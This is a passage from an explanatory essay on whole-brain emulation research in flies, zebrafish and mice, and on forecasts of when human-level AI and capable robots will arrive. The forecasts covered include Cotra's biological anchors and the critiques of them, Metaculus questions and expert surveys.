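| Signalling take-off when a dark disc expands | No | Yes | A separate model of early vision, and a detector to read the signal |
| Walking on six legs | No | No | A hand-built controller, which the brain could command |
| Stable flight | No | No | A trained controller, which the brain could command |

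The feeding response persisted when he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but nearly vanished when he shuffled the numbers of synapses. Feeding therefore depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, but not on which individual cells connect. If that holds for other abilities, an emulation could tolerate some tracing errors.

The reflex that resists a push still worked in 39 of 40 combinations of fly and device after springs, motors and other devices replaced the simulated muscles. This is good evidence that the wiring produces the reflex. Walking speed in the tests, by contrast, depended on how quickly the devices could respond, and ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second.

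Some of these results may be due to chance, because he usually compared the real network with only five shuffled ones for each kind of shuffle. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time. The strongest results are those that hold in both flies and under several kinds of shuffle. Results for the same fly can also differ between tests. In the female, MN9 fired 1.9 times a second in the test by Minnick and colleagues but about 20 times a second in his, which used a different release of the synapse data and some corrected neurons.

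### The fish whose brain researchers can film

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly, but it is a vertebrate, and its brain is transparent. Researchers can film about 80 per cent of it at once, though too slowly to catch every spike. They have also scanned several whole brains in enough detail to see synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that software had traced the neurons but people were still correcting the results.

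This also makes it possible to test whether models can predict what the brain will do next. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it watched moving patterns and other scenes, and set a public benchmark in which models are given part of the recording and forecast the rest. They chose a fish whose wiring researchers were also mapping, so modellers will be able to check whether its connectome improves the forecasts, and whether a shuffled connectome improves them just as much. But a model can forecast well using only correlations between neurons, so good forecasts would not make it an emulation.

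The wiring has already explained one skill, holding the eyes still. After an eye movement, the brain has to keep the eye muscles pulling, or the eyes drift back to the centre. Hindbrain neurons do this by adding up eye-velocity commands to get a position, then firing steadily until the next command. Simulations based on the mapped wiring accurately predicted this activity. Simulated fish with bodies also turn and swim along with moving stripes, as real larvae do to avoid drifting in a current, but their builders had no finished connectome.

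### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to individual synapses is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It makes up 0.2 per cent of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Before slicing it, the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the living mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what cells respond to with how they connect. Cells that respond to similar things were more likely to connect to each other.

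The best models of these responses do not use the mouse brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images it had not been trained on, and it adapted to another mouse after a short recording from that animal. The network simulates the visual cortex but does not emulate it, because its internal connections are not the mouse's.

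Other teams simulate the circuits themselves but have to guess much of the wiring from statistics. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Neither this model nor the work on the cubic millimetre of visual cortex has produced a mouse's behaviour. The cubic millimetre could not do so on its own, because it does not control any muscles.

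Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. Even twenty electron microscopes could not image the whole brain by early 2028, so Eon's plan to emulate a mouse by then looks unrealistic, unless Eon means something far less complete than a copy of one mouse's wiring.

### Human-sized simulations

Simulations reached the size of a human brain long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and took 50 days to compute one second of activity. The 2024 Fudan simulation, nearly as large, computed one second in two minutes, about 36,000 times as fast. In both cases, the researchers had to invent most of the connections.

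The Fudan model resembled a brain in one respect. Its activity produced a signal that closely matched the blood-oxygen changes in a scan of its human subject at rest. But the team had adjusted the model to match such scans, and each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A vast number of different networks could produce the same averages, including many that could not support memory or control movement.

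A simulation can match a brain's size and still fail to reproduce even a simple response. When Muñoz Arias shuffled connections across the fly's whole nervous system, the network kept every neuron and the same number of synapses, but MN9 no longer fired when the simulated fly tasted sugar. Nobody knows how inaccurate the wiring is in the human-sized simulations.

### Coordination and learning

Simulations that copy an animal's wiring have reproduced short, local actions, such as extending a proboscis, stiffening a joint or holding an eye still. They have not yet reproduced walking or flying, which require many circuits to work together with a body. A real fly's nervous system coordinates six legs, so the simulations are missing something. Muñoz Arias suggests three possible reasons: the number of synapses is a poor guide to a connection's strength, the models lack neuromodulators and most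 gap junctions, and the simulated body may move unlike a real one. In free flight, his simulated fly lost half its rotation in about half a wingbeat, whereas a real fly takes about two wingbeats.

Emulation could still work under any of these explanations, because researchers can take more measurements and improve the simulated body. For now, though, training a controller works better than copying a nervous system. A trained controller keeps the simulated fly in the air, while a simulated fly run by the copied nervous system tipped over in less than a quarter of a second, even with simulated muscles and balance organs. Developers who only want a machine that walks therefore have no reason to start from a connectome.

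Learning is further behind. Minnick and colleagues added learning to one class of synapse in the fly's smell-learning centre, where a reinforcement signal weakened connections that had recently been active. All 20 simulated flies approached an odour before training, and none reached it afterwards. But flies that received the signal without the odour avoided the odour just as much, so the flies had not learned to associate it with the signal. About 68 per cent of the centre's main cells fired for any odour, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. After the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, only flies that received the odour and signal together learned to avoid the odour.

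That is a real success, but the researchers supplied the learning rule, the reinforcement and the correction, and a hand-written rule still controlled how the fly turned. None of the simulated animals has learned a new movement, so this approach has barely been tested on dexterity. Copied wiring can reproduce the fly's joint reflex, and a person who tightens their grip on a slipping glass may be using a somewhat similar fast circuit. But learning how hard to turn a corroded nut takes years of practice with a hand, and there is not yet a connectome of an animal with hands.

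## What the answers do to forecast dates

To turn a view about difficulty into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much work is left and how fast it is getting done. If the difficulty is computing power, both can be measured in FLOP. If the difficulty is copying a brain, the forecaster needs the price of scanning and the pace of experiments. If AI needs only the brain's way of learning, the date depends on when someone discovers it, which no trend predicts. This helps explain why Byrnes's range is as wide as 5 to 25 years.

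Forecasters also have to decide what counts as arrival. Some definitions require a robot, some exclude physical jobs, and others don't mention the matter.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on the brain's computing power is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. She defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Her definition leaves open whether the AI must do physical work. A machine that replaced workers across much of the economy would qualify, but so might an automated scientist with no body whose inventions had the same effect on growth.

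Cotra used six anchors to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it.

The *lifetime anchor* starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in its first thirty years or so. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, for example, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. She then raised the median again, to 10^28 FLOP, because companies could already afford the low end of her range and had not produced transformative AI.

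The *evolution anchor* counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The total is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, although they counted insects. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. The post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that this omission is reasonable for a model trained on text, but hard to justify for creatures that evolve in a simulated world. Cotra thought it unlikely that training would take more computation than the total, partly because machines had learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less than evolution used.

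Three *neural network anchors* assume a model somewhat larger than the brain that learns as today's networks do. Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP/s when it runs at human speed, and P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The model needs 1,700 × P^0.8 examples. H is the effective horizon, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

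Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s:

3,600 seconds × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. Models have since learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though these are simpler than most commercial games.

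For transformative AI, the horizon could be about half a minute, nine hours or a year. Cotra thought it might be long because evolution had selected animals for how well they learned over whole lifetimes. But she thought repetitive manual work, such as tying knots and folding, might need only a short horizon, because a trainer can quickly see whether a knot has held. In her model, a task takes more compute to learn if feedback is slow, regardless of how long ago the ability behind it evolved. Erdil's argument from evolution gives nearly the opposite ranking of which tasks are hard.

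The *genome anchor* keeps the long horizon but allows only 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. It suits someone who agrees with Zador that evolution stored the important abilities in a compact form. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

The table gives her medians and the probability she assigned to each anchor. The last two columns are simple extrapolations from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, roughly what the largest training runs then used, and assume steady growth of 3.6 or 10.7 times a year.

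| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

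She gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess was an 18 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. Her conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090, while her aggressive ones raised the chance by 2036 to 45 per cent.

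Her median is later than most dates in the slower column because she did not assume steady growth. For several anchors, she also allowed better algorithms to reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 100 or 1,000 by the end of the century.

### How fast computing really grew

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, examines why the date now looks too late. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which is the amount of computation developers can use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms, would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, because computation alone grew by a factor of about 3.6 and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient.

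About twelve orders of magnitude separated the training runs of 2020 from the middle of her range. The time needed to cover that distance is:

- at 3.6 times a year, 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 22 years, which gives 2042
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 12 years, which gives 2032

Most of the error was in the forecast for algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 per cent a year. She chose a lower rate partly because she thought transformative AI might require separate progress on vision, language and motor control. Allowing for the older abilities, vision and motor control, therefore helped make her date later.

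Tripling every year makes algorithms 100 times as efficient in a little over four years and 1,000 times as efficient in a little over six. If that rate has held since 2020, most or all of the improvement she allowed for the whole century has already happened.

Crox also put the new growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which covers cognitive work and includes AI's help with AI research. This moved the median from 2043 to 2030. The 2030 date depends on rapid growth continuing. Much of the growth in computation comes from companies spending more each year, and they cannot keep multiplying their budgets indefinitely.

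Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, a gap that effective compute would cover in 23 years at the slower rate and in under 13 at the faster one. On the simple extrapolation, effective compute has already passed Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, yet the economy is not growing ten times as fast. This is evidence against the idea that current methods need only somewhat more computation than a brain performs during childhood, but not against Byrnes's view that developers lack the right method.

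### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920, but no estimate of a bird's energy use would have predicted the change. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

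*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that most of this criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Five years later, Astral Codex Ten concluded that, as Cotra expected, no new approach had replaced deep learning and progress had been smooth enough to measure. But it agreed with Yudkowsky that the date would be earlier than 2050, because existing methods had improved quickly.

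Alexander noticed one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. He thought it was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. His view is debatable, because these models gain ability from computation they use while answering, and Cotra's estimates cover only the computation used in training.

Alexander also thinks recent progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor. The research group METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for one model. But METR's measure is different from Cotra's horizon. A model trained with feedback every few seconds may still learn to complete long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor assumes.

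A newer objection seems stronger. It comes from David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated the efficiency of machines relative to brains by comparing human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI in 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet over 20 years, algorithms would become about 190 times as efficient even at Cotra's rate of 30 per cent a year, and over 3 billion times as efficient if their efficiency tripled every year. Her starting point could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude, whatever the growth rate.

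Averaging the anchors doesn't remove this problem. An average reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the anchors are rival theories about what training requires, and all of them could be wrong. Alexander finds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast, and admits that the original average may have been plausible by luck.

### What a body adds to the calculation

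Cotra's formula gives a rough estimate of the time developers could save by leaving out vision and movement. Removing the cerebellum and all the mapped areas of the cortex would reduce the computation needed to run a brain by a factor of nine. If the number of parameters fell in proportion, training would need about 52 times less computation (9 × 9^0.8). That would save 1.7 years at the faster growth rate and about three years at the slower one, assuming that reasoning doesn't need the removed parts.

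The formula assumes, however, that developers have all the data and training environments they need, which is much closer to the truth for text than for touch. The need to reproduce physical ability could therefore delay human-level AI by far more than three years, and a compute forecast would not show that delay.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The prediction site Metaculus has two questions that help to isolate the effect. One is when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, answer questions that require common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam given images of its pages, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

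The other asks about the "first general AI system". This system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, answer questions across many academic subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when given a suitable robot body.

On Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for a weakly general AI system and October 2032 for a general one. Only the question about the general system requires robotics.

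Robotics probably explains much of this four-year gap, but not necessarily all of it. Leading models already do very well on academic and programming tests, so those requirements should add little. The longer Turing test could add more. The first question also has restrictions that might delay its resolution for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as a limit on how many past exams the system may have trained on. Without them, the gap might be wider. Assembling a model car at a table is also much easier than plumbing, so four years is not an estimate of how much longer AI will take to match humans at physical tasks too.

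### Why surveys give later dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116, 69 years later.

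Both questions include physical work, so sensorimotor abilities explain none of the 69-year gap. Slow adoption should not explain it either, because neither question asks when employers will replace people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The respondents were apparently reacting to the wording, perhaps because "every occupation" brings surgeons and carpenters to mind more readily than "every task" does.

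The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out most physical work. It requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put the chance of such AI arriving before 2100 at 80 per cent. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a good forecasting record) gave 2047.

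These dates are about 15 to 18 years later than Metaculus's date for a system that includes a robot. If physical ability were the main influence on forecasts, the order would be reversed. The institute's standard is much higher in other respects, because a system must outperform about nine in ten people in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and management. The forecasters are also different people. These two differences evidently affect the dates more than the model car task does.

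A clean comparison would require asking the same forecasters the same question with and without physical jobs. The Metaculus questions come closest of these pairs, but they also differ in several other requirements.

### Dates for capable robots

Forecasts for robots differ widely. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for when a robot could run a household by itself was around 2030. In his *Predictions Scorecard* of January 2026, Brooks predicted that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. Both men have founded robot companies, and their forecasts suit the kinds of robots those companies build.

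The two predictions don't directly contradict each other, because a robot might cook, clean and fold laundry with hands much worse than a person's if it had enough time and the right tools. Still, 2030 looks early for a robot to run a whole household. Figure's robot often fails even at making beds and folding towels in unfamiliar homes, and many household jobs need touch.

The date also depends on which explanation of Moravec's paradox is right. If robots mainly lack data, the 2030s are plausible, because data collection is growing quickly enough. If they lack inherited algorithms or durable hands, Brooks's date could be too early.

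### Dates for emulation

Schons, the 2025 report's project lead, gives dates and costs for emulation with very wide margins. He thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, is possible in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Either could cost ten times as much. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to nearly 2100 at the latest.

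The human budget is lower than the roughly $100 billion he gives for the first human connectome alone. He bases the larger figure on today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the two estimates are consistent only if equipment becomes much cheaper. He also calls these budgets and dates optimistic.

The mouse and human dates differ mainly because the human brain is larger. Sensorimotor abilities have little to do with the difference, because an emulation of either brain would include them.

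If the Metaculus forecasts are roughly right, AI will match people at most computer-based work well before anyone emulates a human brain. AI could then speed up emulation by correcting traced neurons, designing experiments and writing simulation software. But Schons doubts that these gains would extend to the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

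Even if AI could do all the analysis instantly, emulation would probably follow human-level AI by at least a year. Researchers would need months to grow neurons and measure how they change with experience. They would also want a working mouse emulation before scanning a human brain. Preparing a human brain chemically takes weeks, and imaging it in a year would require thousands of microscopes that nobody has built. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so more money can't shorten the total much.

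A year is therefore close to a minimum, assuming AI can run a laboratory or direct the people who do. If AI could reason but robots could not handle tissue well, the wait would depend on how many skilled technicians the project could train.

### The forecasts compared

The dates in the table are medians unless it says otherwise.

| What has to arrive | Abilities required | Date | Source | Date of forecast |
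|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Enough to make the economy grow ten times as fast; physical work not specified | 2050 | Cotra | 2020 |
| General AI in Davidson's model, with measured growth rates | Cognitive work | 2030 | Crox, reported by Astral Codex Ten | 2025 |
| Weakly general AI | Conversation, common sense, a mathematics exam and a video game; no robot | August 2028 | Metaculus | July 2026 |
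| First general AI system | A harder Turing test, academic knowledge, programming and assembling a model car | October 2032 | Metaculus | July 2026 |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | All work, including physical | 2047 | AI Impacts | 2023 |
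| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | All work, including physical | 2116 | AI Impacts | 2023 |
| A robot that runs a household | Household work, including physical | About 2030 | Levine | September 2025 |
| Practical robot dexterity close to a human hand's | Skilled handling | After 2036 (a prediction, not a median) | Brooks | January 2026 |
| Mouse emulation | Everything a mouse brain does | 2030s, or up to ten years later (an estimate, not a median) | Schons | 2026 |
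| Human emulation | Everything a human brain does, but not one person's memories | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later (an estimate, not a median) | Schons | 2026 |
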